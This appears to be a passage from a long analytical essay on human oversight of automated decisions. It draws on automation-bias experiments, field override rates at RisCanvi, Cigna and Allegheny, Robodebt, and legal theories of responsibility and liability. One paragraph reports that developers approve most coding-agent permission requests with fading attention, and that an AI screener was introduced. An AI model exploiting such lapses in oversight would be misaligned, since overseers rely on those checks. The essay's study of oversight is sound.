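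The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house research service, ran an experiment with about 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The professionals' own prejudices still affected decisions made with the fair system, but those decisions were less biased by gender, so fixing the software did more than having a person supervise it. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule the system.

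### Experiments with generative AI

All of this evidence predates the current generation of models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

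The second figure comes from only 171 results, because more than nine in ten of the experiments never measured the AI on its own. Those experiments cannot show whether a reviewer improves on the machine, which a legislator who wants errors corrected needs to know. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because publication is slow, many of them must have tested models much weaker than today's. If the earlier pattern holds, a reviewer would reduce a stronger model's accuracy more than a weaker one's.

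Averages like these don't show what it is like to check a modern system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve experts in psychology and computer science 82 test answers graded by OpenAI's o4-mini model. The experts had 20 minutes to find the model's mistakes, or about 15 seconds per answer, which is almost twice what the benefits officer has for a file. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the model tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The study examined what overseers need and did not measure how many errors the experts caught.

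### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and propose that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test, and so does an override that the organisation ignores.
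- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders takes this away.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

They also think the first three are enough to make someone morally responsible, which leads to their slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, an organisation can fairly blame an ineffective overseer only if her sole failing was that she did not care.

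The table applies the four conditions to the experiments.

| Experiment | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator (Skitka) | Yes | Yes, from reliable gauges | Strained by the joystick task | Probably, though students earned only course credit |
| Defendants (Green and Chen) | Yes | Poor: no useful extra facts, and no sense of the tool's accuracy | Probably | Yes, with a bonus for accuracy |
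| Hiring and lending (Joint Research Centre) | Yes | Limited by a lack of guidance | Probably | Mixed: company interests came first |
| Grading (Faas and colleagues) | Only within an exercise | Partial: model answers, but little insight into the AI | Strained by the time limit | Yes |

The flight simulator experiment is the hardest for this theory to explain. The students could press the right button, had a gauge that was never wrong and no obvious reason to want to fail, yet they obeyed about two-thirds of the false instructions. Sterz and her co-authors could reply that automation bias had weakened the students' self-control or kept them from using the information on the screen. But if every failure counts as proof that a condition was missing, the conditions can't be used to predict which overseers will fail. They are more useful as a checklist for designing the overseer's job.

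Removing one condition may also weaken another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one.

By this checklist, the benefits officer has causal power, since she can grant the benefit. The payslips would give her epistemic access if she had time to read them. Her manager's target weakens both her self-control and her reasons for using it.

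### What helps, and by how much

Skitka's group tested several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students who had only the usual instructions obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six false instructions. Those who learned about automation bias beforehand obeyed 2.59, about a third fewer. Telling students that they must verify each instruction, displaying the word "Verify" beside it, or adding a second person made no reliable difference. None of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

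These results give some support to the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias, which looks weak as written, but cast doubt on its rule that two people must verify a biometric match. The comparison is inexact because the Act requires two separate checks, whereas the second student helped watch the same screen while doing multiplication problems.

Another remedy is to have people make their own prediction before they see the machine's. Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which compared five ways of using a risk tool with having no tool. In the experiments, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged loan applicants. Participants were most accurate when they predicted first and could revise after seeing the tool's prediction. Telling people the true outcome after each case did not reliably make them more accurate than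 people with no tool. Under none of the five approaches could participants judge the tool's accuracy or rely on it more when it was right.

A benefits office could copy the best version by hiding the coloured bar until the officer had formed her own view. She would then have to read the file, which would help the cook but use up most of the time the software saved.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. But the studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways, and a larger gain over people working alone does not show that the reviewer improved on the AI.

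Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 data, when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the combination did better than the stronger of the two alone. Sterz and her co-authors describe one method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. This method has made decisions more accurate for some tasks.

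It would fit badly with Article 22, because the cases the software decides alone would be solely automated. It might not have helped the cook either, because her software registered no uncertainty about its sum and so would probably have sent the refusal without showing anyone the file.

If the law holds people liable for a decision, it matters whether accountability makes them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. A later study by members of the same group, published in 2000, found less automation bias among students whom the experimenters held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. This is some evidence that people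 check a decision better when they must answer for it, but it comes from students rather than pilots.

Such findings could also affect which precautions the law expects an employer to take. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, explains that German courts expect a business to take "possible" and "reasonable" precautions, and proposes using research from other disciplines to work out what these are when people and AI decide together. A short course that prevents a third of commission errors would be a strong candidate for such a precaution. An office that relied on a "Verify" label would find it harder to show that it had done enough.

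### What laboratories leave out

The crowdworkers in Green and Chen's first experiment took about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to $2. None risked losing a job or being sued over a bad prediction, and no one was jailed because of one. Experienced staff with more at stake might do better, although the studies of pilots and of recruitment and banking professionals give little reason to expect a large difference.

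Other features of laboratory experiments probably make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, far more often than most organisations would tolerate, so the students had frequent reminders to be careful. People also tend to concentrate when a researcher is watching. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also can't measure the loss of skill over several years that worried Bainbridge.

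Researchers need tasks with a known right answer, which excludes many decisions that depend on discretion or mercy. They also usually limit reviewers to the information on the screen. The officer's greatest potential advantage over the software was that she could phone the cook and ask why two companies had reported her wages. Hardly any of this research tests how well reviewers do when they can make such inquiries.

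It is also unclear how a real threat of liability would change the officer's behaviour. She might open more files, or she might follow the red bar more closely, since a refusal that matches the software's recommendation is easier to defend than a payment that goes against it. Records of how often officials overrule their software can show what they do under that threat, but not what the same people would do without it.

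## Records from systems in use: how often reviewers intervene

Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a scoring protocol called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will harm themselves, become violent in prison, break the conditions of a temporary release or reoffend. Staff interview each inmate about every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors. The software returns a risk level, which informs decisions on leave, transfers and parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people work with RisCanvi daily, and a hundred of them are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the inmate.

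Catalan justice staff nearly always accept the output of the RisCanvi algorithm. Telos, a Spanish magazine, cites a count by the newspaper *La Vanguardia* that found staff had overruled the algorithm in 3.2% of its 89,638 uses, or about 2,900 times. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that validators and software agreed in at least 95% of cases. Euronews (2024) reported an outside audit's estimate that RisCanvi had directly affected about 7,713 people's cases as of 2022.

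Clerks at Poland's job centres overrode their system even less often. From 2014, the centres used a 24-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could apply for. Clerks had to give a reason for overriding the computer's choice, but not for accepting it. In early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Later figures were higher but still below 4%.

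The clerks often agreed with the software despite dissatisfaction with it. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But most staff lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The recorded rate also missed some interventions by staff. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A clerk could choose questionnaire answers that led to the profile she thought right, and the statistics would then count her as agreeing with the computer. Some prison professionals in Catalonia have similarly described offsetting a high value for one risk factor with a low value for another until the score matches their own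 judgment.

Poland abolished the system in 2019. State auditors had found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the constitutional court had ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used. The decision to abolish it came from outside the job centres, where clerks had been free to overrule the software for five years.

### What a 3% override rate can mean

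Suppose a benefits office's software decides 1,000 applications and gets 30 of them (3%) wrong, and its officers also override 3% of the results. If they override exactly the 30 wrong decisions, every applicant gets the right one. If they override 30 correct decisions instead, 60 applicants get the wrong one.

| Overrides that hit an error | Errors left in place | Errors the officers added | Wrong decisions in total |
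|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 58 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

All four offices would report the same override rate. In the second row, half the overrides are right, but the office makes as many mistakes as the software would have made alone. An officer who overrode 30 files at random would do about as well as the office in the third row.

With *e* again for the software's error rate, and *c* and *s* for the reviewer's chances of correcting a wrong output and spoiling a right one,

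override rate = *c* × *e* + *s* × (1 − *e*).

An office that knows *e* still has one equation with two unknowns. A low override rate may mean that the software is usually right or that nobody is checking its results, and a high rate may come from careful reading or from prejudice. A manager who ordered staff to override 10% of results would get more overrides, but not necessarily better ones.

A low override rate does, however, limit how much good reviewers can do. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, compared risk levels with what inmates later did. On the full 43-factor scale, 72% of the people who later reoffended violently had not been rated "high", while about 10% of those who did not reoffend violently had been rated "high". About 7% of the people in the data reoffended violently. If we treat "high" as a prediction of violence and anything lower as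 a prediction of none, roughly 140 of every 1,000 ratings are wrong. Reviewers who overrode 3.2% of ratings could have corrected at most 32 of those errors.

The comparison is loose because the 3.2% covers all of RisCanvi's risk types and several versions of the software. It also doesn't show that the validators were careless. Nobody can know in advance which inmates will reoffend, and an estimate that someone has a one-in-five chance of reoffending isn't wrong just because he doesn't. The school cook's case is different because the payslips that proved the software wrong were already in her file. Override rates are easier to interpret for errors like the one in her case, which a reviewer could have found at the time.

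An office could find out what its override rate means by giving a random sample of files, including ones where the officer agreed with the software, to someone who has time to read them and hasn't seen the result. It could also check whether overrides rise when the software gets worse. When the cook's employer changed payroll companies in March, many of her colleagues probably had their wages counted twice too. If officers were reading the files, they should have overridden more refusals that month.

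### Refusals by the batch

Records of how long reviewers spend on each case are less ambiguous, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. The Cigna lawsuit followed an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which obtained internal records from the insurer. Cigna's system, PXDX, compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for that condition. If they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal.

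In two months of 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had received the care before the review.

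The records list only refusals, so they do not show how many flagged claims the doctors decided to pay. The doctors may also have studied a few claims carefully and left thousands unread, which an average would not show. But former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and if so, they had no basis for an override.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna could not leave the doctors out. A former executive who helped devise the company's PXDX system said that some colleagues thought it might be in a legal grey area, but that the company's lawyers approved it. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. But Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were truly rubber-stamping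 the software's output would find it hard to comply with the state's requirements.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when the company refused his claim for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. A law like Britain's, which mainly provides human review to people who ask for it, would do little for the 95% of patients Cigna expected not to appeal.

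Even doctors who had 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds complained about the pace. In an article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, former Cigna medical director Debby Day recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do a good job in the four minutes the company allowed for approving treatment in advance.

### Permission requests from coding agents

Software developers now make similar decisions many times a day, when AI coding agents ask for permission to run a command or change a file. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention after a while. The figure is ambiguous in the same way as RisCanvi's, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

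A second Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, suggests that approvals are only part of how people supervise agents. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Counting only approvals would understate how much they oversee the agent.

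Anthropic responded to the approval figures by offering a mode in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions, so the user does not have to approve each one. It could do this because no law generally requires a developer to approve each command. Cigna could not drop the doctor's signature, so it made signing take as little effort as possible.

### Overrides that followed the errors

The best field evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

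Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what the screeners saw and did. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. An override rate alone does not show whether overrides are more common when the tool is wrong.

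In a summary of the study, Gupta (2020) stresses the importance of letting staff consider additional information. The screeners had heard from the caller and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so they had other evidence to weigh against a strange score. An important limit of the study is that the researchers counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault, and did not establish which decisions were best for the children.

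Officers in the American federal supervision system, who monitor people after a conviction, may also override a risk level they think is mistaken. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that these overrides did not improve prediction. Nearly all of them raised the person's risk level. The officers may have had good reasons in particular cases, but raising the level is also safer for them. An officer who lowers someone's risk level may have to explain herself if that person commits a crime, whereas hardly anyone will complain that an officer was too cautious.

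Reviewers sometimes override a system for reasons other than improving its predictions. Virginia began giving judges risk scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

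Age was part of the explanation. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges were systematically lenient towards them. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less culpable. This leniency would count as an error if judges were assessed on prediction alone, but it is a reason to have a judge under the justification explanation.

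### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's welfare agency began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that removed most of the human checking of people's reported income. The agency had long compared this income with tax records, and when the two did not match, an officer investigated and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, software divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. People had to explain any difference themselves. If they could not, or did not reply, the agency could demand repayment based on the average.

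Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. The average would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she earned nothing. Like the cook, she would have been in trouble because software had assigned real wages to the wrong dates.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be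 misled. Morrison denied this. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct.

The government refunded about A$750 million and cancelled debts it had not yet collected. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

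Robodebt removed the officers' investigations and also relied on averaging far more heavily than before, so its failure does not show that officers would have prevented the unlawful debts. An officer under orders to apply the average would have produced the same debts. The old process certainly limited their number, though. Officers had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, whereas the automated scheme at its height sent out about that many letters each week. The slowness of human work protected people whether or not the officers were good at spotting mistakes.

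The case is also relevant to the liability explanation, because people recovered money from the state and the commission identified the ministers and senior officials responsible, even though there was no officer to blame for approving each decision. The commission recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, that agencies explain in plain language how the systems work, and that outside experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, but it did not ask for a human in every decision.

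### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

Both kinds of evidence suggest that people accept most of a machine's output, but the two differ on whether people can tell when it is wrong. In Green and Chen's experiments, participants could not judge how accurate the tool was. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes another experiment in which people tended to make smaller adjustments to recommendations with larger errors, whereas nearly the opposite happened in Allegheny County.

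The most likely reason is that the screeners had experience and more information. According to the Oxford post, the results of human oversight are likely to depend on the reviewer's expertise and access to the data behind a recommendation. This would also explain why the two groups differed over race. Green and Chen's participants raised risk estimates more often for black defendants than for white ones. But Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of screening in Allegheny and found that the screeners reduced the gap between the rates at which black and white children were selected for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

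Experience and information may not be enough to make reviewers intervene where the workplace discourages disagreement. Polish clerks met the people they were classifying, which Green and Chen's participants never did, and still overrode less than 4% of results. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that the way staff oversee software depends on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and that earlier research focused too much on the limits of human thinking. A short experiment can't reproduce the position of a clerk whose supervisor may later ask why they overrode the software.

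The organisation under scrutiny usually produces the field records, which weakens them as evidence. The Cigna figures came out through journalists, and the Polish government kept its scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to survey practitioners about how often they overrule AI and to watch them at work. Until there is more research of this kind, it is too early to conclude, as *El Estado algorítmico* does, that the AI Act's requirement of human oversight is ineffective in practice. That study draws on RisCanvi and a Spanish police tool for assessing domestic violence. Low override rates alone cannot establish that oversight is ineffective, and the Allegheny results are evidence against that conclusion as a general rule.

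## Theories linking control to responsibility and liability

A reviewer who accepts nearly everything a machine produces is still named on the decisions that turn out to be wrong. Most people would hesitate to blame her for all of them, because she didn't know about the mistakes or couldn't have prevented them. Philosophers generally agree that blame requires knowledge and control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) held that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

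Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A person can therefore have to pay for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it.

The benefits officer is a borderline case, because she could have granted the school cook's application but could have learned of the mistake only by missing her manager's target.

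### Machines that nobody can predict

We usually hold the operator of a machine responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. Matthias explained this division in terms of control. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, so whoever switches it on can predict the result and accepts responsibility for it.

Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The building's owner gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have foreseen the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The delay was also not a defect in the ordinary sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. He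 called such cases a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no human had enough control over the machine to deserve the blame.

Matthias rejected the idea that having a person check every output would close the gap, in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He argued that hospitals would use the software where they had no pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if every one came with an expert to check it. The benefits office does have officers, but the same economics apply because it bought the software to save their time.

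The cook's case does not fall into this gap, because the software did not learn and the provider could have found the double count by testing it on one applicant with two payrolls. Much of the software that governments use to make decisions is similarly predictable, and when it fails, somebody has usually been careless.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own, and asked whom a court should try for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less they can predict its choices. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. But if the aircraft selects its own targets, she would be held responsible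 for a choice she did not make. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

He compared these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

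Sparrow expected human approval of each attack to avoid the problem for a while, but he doubted this would last because combat was becoming too fast for people and an enemy could jam the radio link to the human. He also noted that the problem returns when a person bases the final decision on a machine's work, as a fighter pilot does when firing at an icon that software has marked "hostile". Sparrow conceded that an army could assign responsibility to the commanding officer, but thought this would sometimes punish her for things she could not control. Elish later called this injustice a moral crumple zone.

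### Taking responsibility and assigning it

Other philosophers deny that the gap is real. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Schieman, also replying to Sparrow, grants that people who release lethal robots are in an obvious sense responsible for what the robots do.

One defense of this view is that people take on responsibility when they choose to rely on a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the result is random, so she can't blame the coin for it. Likewise, an office that buys software with a known error rate knows that it will wrong some applicants, even if it can't predict which ones.

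Matthias anticipated this reply and wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about any particular lift, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible. This conclusion seems hasty. We blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though she doesn't know which child she might hit, or whether she will hit one at all.

But the reply justifies blame only when someone took an unreasonable risk, as the driver did. If the office tested its software properly and found that it made half as many mistakes as the officers, using it was reasonable, and an applicant whom it wrongly refuses has nobody to blame. The same gap in blame follows any accident that is nobody's fault, and Matthias himself observed that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. He treated moral responsibility and legal liability together,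 which makes the gap look more threatening than it is, since an insurer can pay a victim without anyone deciding who was to blame.

The other defence is that the law can assign responsibility to a role. Ships' captains and government ministers, for example, answer for things they did not personally do. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". Chesterman explains that transport law generally presumes that a person is in charge, sometimes because otherwise nobody could be held to account for a wrong or a crime. This directly supports the liability explanation, at least in transport.

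Whether it is fair to assign responsibility to someone in a role depends on the powers that come with it. A minister can reorganise a department and a captain can refuse to sail. A benefits officer can't reduce her caseload or change the software, and she may not have known what she was accepting when she took the job. The law can name someone as responsible without giving them any control. Chesterman, for example, calls the backup driver of a self-driving car a legal fiction, because people whose hands are off the wheel rarely stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency.

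Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) propose designing systems, including the organisations around them, so that people keep the kind of control that responsibility requires. They disagree both with those who dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem and with those who expect a new legal or technical tool to remove it.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The name for this kind of control, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 began promoting it as a legal requirement in 2013. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) write in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that many governments welcomed the phrase because it was easy to understand, left room for some autonomous functions and spared them from having to define autonomy. They add that its precise meaning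 is still unsettled. These governments therefore welcomed it before knowing what it would require of them, as the political acceptability explanation would predict.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing definition by extending a theory of moral responsibility to people working with machines. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the theory, hold that people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if a strong enough reason against the action would have led the person to act differently. A man acting under a phobia fails this first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second because the process isn't his own.

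Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have mislabelled a husky in the snow. Meeting the condition therefore depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, as well as on how often it is right.

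The cook's software fails this test. Lawmakers wanted to help people on low incomes, but the software tracked the wages employers reported in a given month. Its output changed in March even though the cook's real income stayed the same.

A system can satisfy the tracking condition without anyone watching it, if it reliably responds to the reasons of its designers or of the legislature. It can also satisfy the condition while carrying out a wrongful decision, so meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good decisions. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war because she wants an unlawful attack, the weapon is under her control and she is to blame for what it does.

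The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect people, and also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The same person must understand both. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the army's responsibility, while commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Neither group meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap.

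Something similar could easily have happened in the cook's case. An engineer at the provider may have known that the software counted wages by reporting date, but assumed that officers read the files. The officer knew that her name was on the letter, but may have assumed that the software could handle a change of payroll company. Telling the officer about the double count or holding the engineer responsible for it might have helped, but a second signature would not have.

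Someone other than the last person to act can meet the tracing condition. A drunk driver can't control her car, but we blame her because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. In the benefits office, the manager made the comparable choice by setting a target that left officers eight seconds per file. On this theory, an inquiry into why the cook was refused benefits should start with that manager and whoever tested the software.

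The theory gives little help with borderline cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track and how reliably, and accept that people with different values will answer differently. But they say that the weakest form of human input, merely being present in the loop, is not enough, particularly for someone who has too little information or too few options to influence the result.

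### Putting liability where it prevents the most harm

To decide who should be liable, economists ask who could prevent future mistakes most cheaply and would do so if they had to pay for them, rather than who deserves to pay for a past mistake.

Suppose a company uses software to make 10,000 decisions, and 200 of them are wrong. Each wrong decision costs the person it affects €5,000. The law requires a human to review every decision, and reviewers cost the company €60 an hour. They can spend ten seconds on each file and catch 20% of the errors, or spend ten minutes and catch 70%.

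| | Ten-second look | Ten-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the reviewers' time | about €1,700 | €100,000 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 140 |
| Errors left | 160 | 60 |
| Harm from those errors | €800,000 | €300,000 |
| Total cost | about €802,000 | €400,000 |

If the company must compensate everyone it harms, it will choose the ten-minute review, because that saves it about €402,000. Nobody then has to define "meaningful" review or inspect the company's offices.

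Now suppose that only the reviewer is liable, and that she has savings of €20,000. The company pays for her time but not for the harm, so it chooses the ten-second look. The 160 victims have lost €800,000 between them and can recover at most €20,000, which is enough to compensate four of them in full.

The threat of liability doesn't make the reviewer more careful either. She loses all €20,000 of her savings once four errors get past her, and even the careful ten-minute review lets through 60. Economists call someone in her position judgment-proof, because a court can't collect more than she owns. The company might have to pay her extra for taking the risk, but even if it reimbursed the full €20,000, the quick look would cost it less than €22,000, compared with at least €100,000 for the careful review. With full reimbursement, the company would prefer the careful review only once her savings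 reached nearly €400,000.

However, making the company liable does not always produce careful review. The ten-minute review costs about €98,000 more than the quick look and catches 100 more errors, or about €980 per extra error caught. The company would choose the quick look and pay compensation if a wrong decision cost its victim only €500, or if the software improved until fewer than about 0.4% of its decisions were wrong. A lawmaker who wanted to minimise total costs would accept this, but one who thought every applicant was owed a considered decision would not, because compensation doesn't provide the reasons that some theories of legal authority require.

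The figures also leave out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If the quick look overturned 0.5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, and each did as much harm as a missed error, it would add 49 errors while removing 40, which is worse than no review. A liable company would still choose the ten-minute review. Even if that review also overturned 49 correct decisions, the total cost would be about €645,000, compared with €1 million with no review.

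### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

Fixing the software may be a much cheaper way to prevent errors than reviewing files. If a double count causes half of the 200 errors, one correction by the provider could prevent 100 of them at this company and further errors at every other customer. A liable company could pay for the correction, but it may not know that the fault exists.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule that gives operators, victims and manufacturers a reason to prevent accidents. An operator whose carelessness causes an accident pays for it, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both were careless, how the loss is divided depends on the version of the rule. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays. Guerra and colleagues call this rule manufacturer residual liability, because economists use "residual liability" for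 the liability that remains when everyone has taken proper care. Parisi makes clear in *Liability or no liability* that the manufacturer pays even if its product had no defect.

The rule deals with a weakness of fault liability. People who can escape liability by taking reasonable care have no reason to do more, and courts can't see every useful precaution. A judge can find out whether an operator ignored a warning, but has little idea how much a manufacturer should have spent on research. Only a party that pays even when it isn't at fault has a reason to take the precautions that courts can't check. Guerra and colleagues think manufacturers' research is the most important of these precautions.

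In their model, the expected harm is

(*w* × *z* / *r*) × *p* × *L*,

where *w* is how much operators use the machine, *z* is how much potential victims are exposed to it, *p* is a probability of an accident that falls as people take more care, *L* is the loss from each accident and *r* is the manufacturer's spending on research. Doubling the research therefore halves the harm. Under the rule, a manufacturer whose customers are careful pays for both the research and the harm, so it keeps spending until one more euro of research saves exactly one euro of harm. Suppose €50,000 of research leaves €200,000 of expected harm. Spending €100,000 would reduce the harm to €100,000 and the total from €250,000 to €200,000. Spending €200,000 would cut the harm to €50,000 but bring the total back up to €250,000, so the manufacturer stops at €100,000.

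The manufacturer can then charge for each use of the machine, at a price that covers its expected liability. This gives operators a reason not to overuse a risky product. Guerra and colleagues think it would be harder to encourage manufacturers to make safer machines by making operators pay for the remaining harm, because a manufacturer can count how often customers use a machine more easily than customers can judge how safe it is. In a competitive market, safer machines would also be cheaper, because their makers would expect to pay less compensation.

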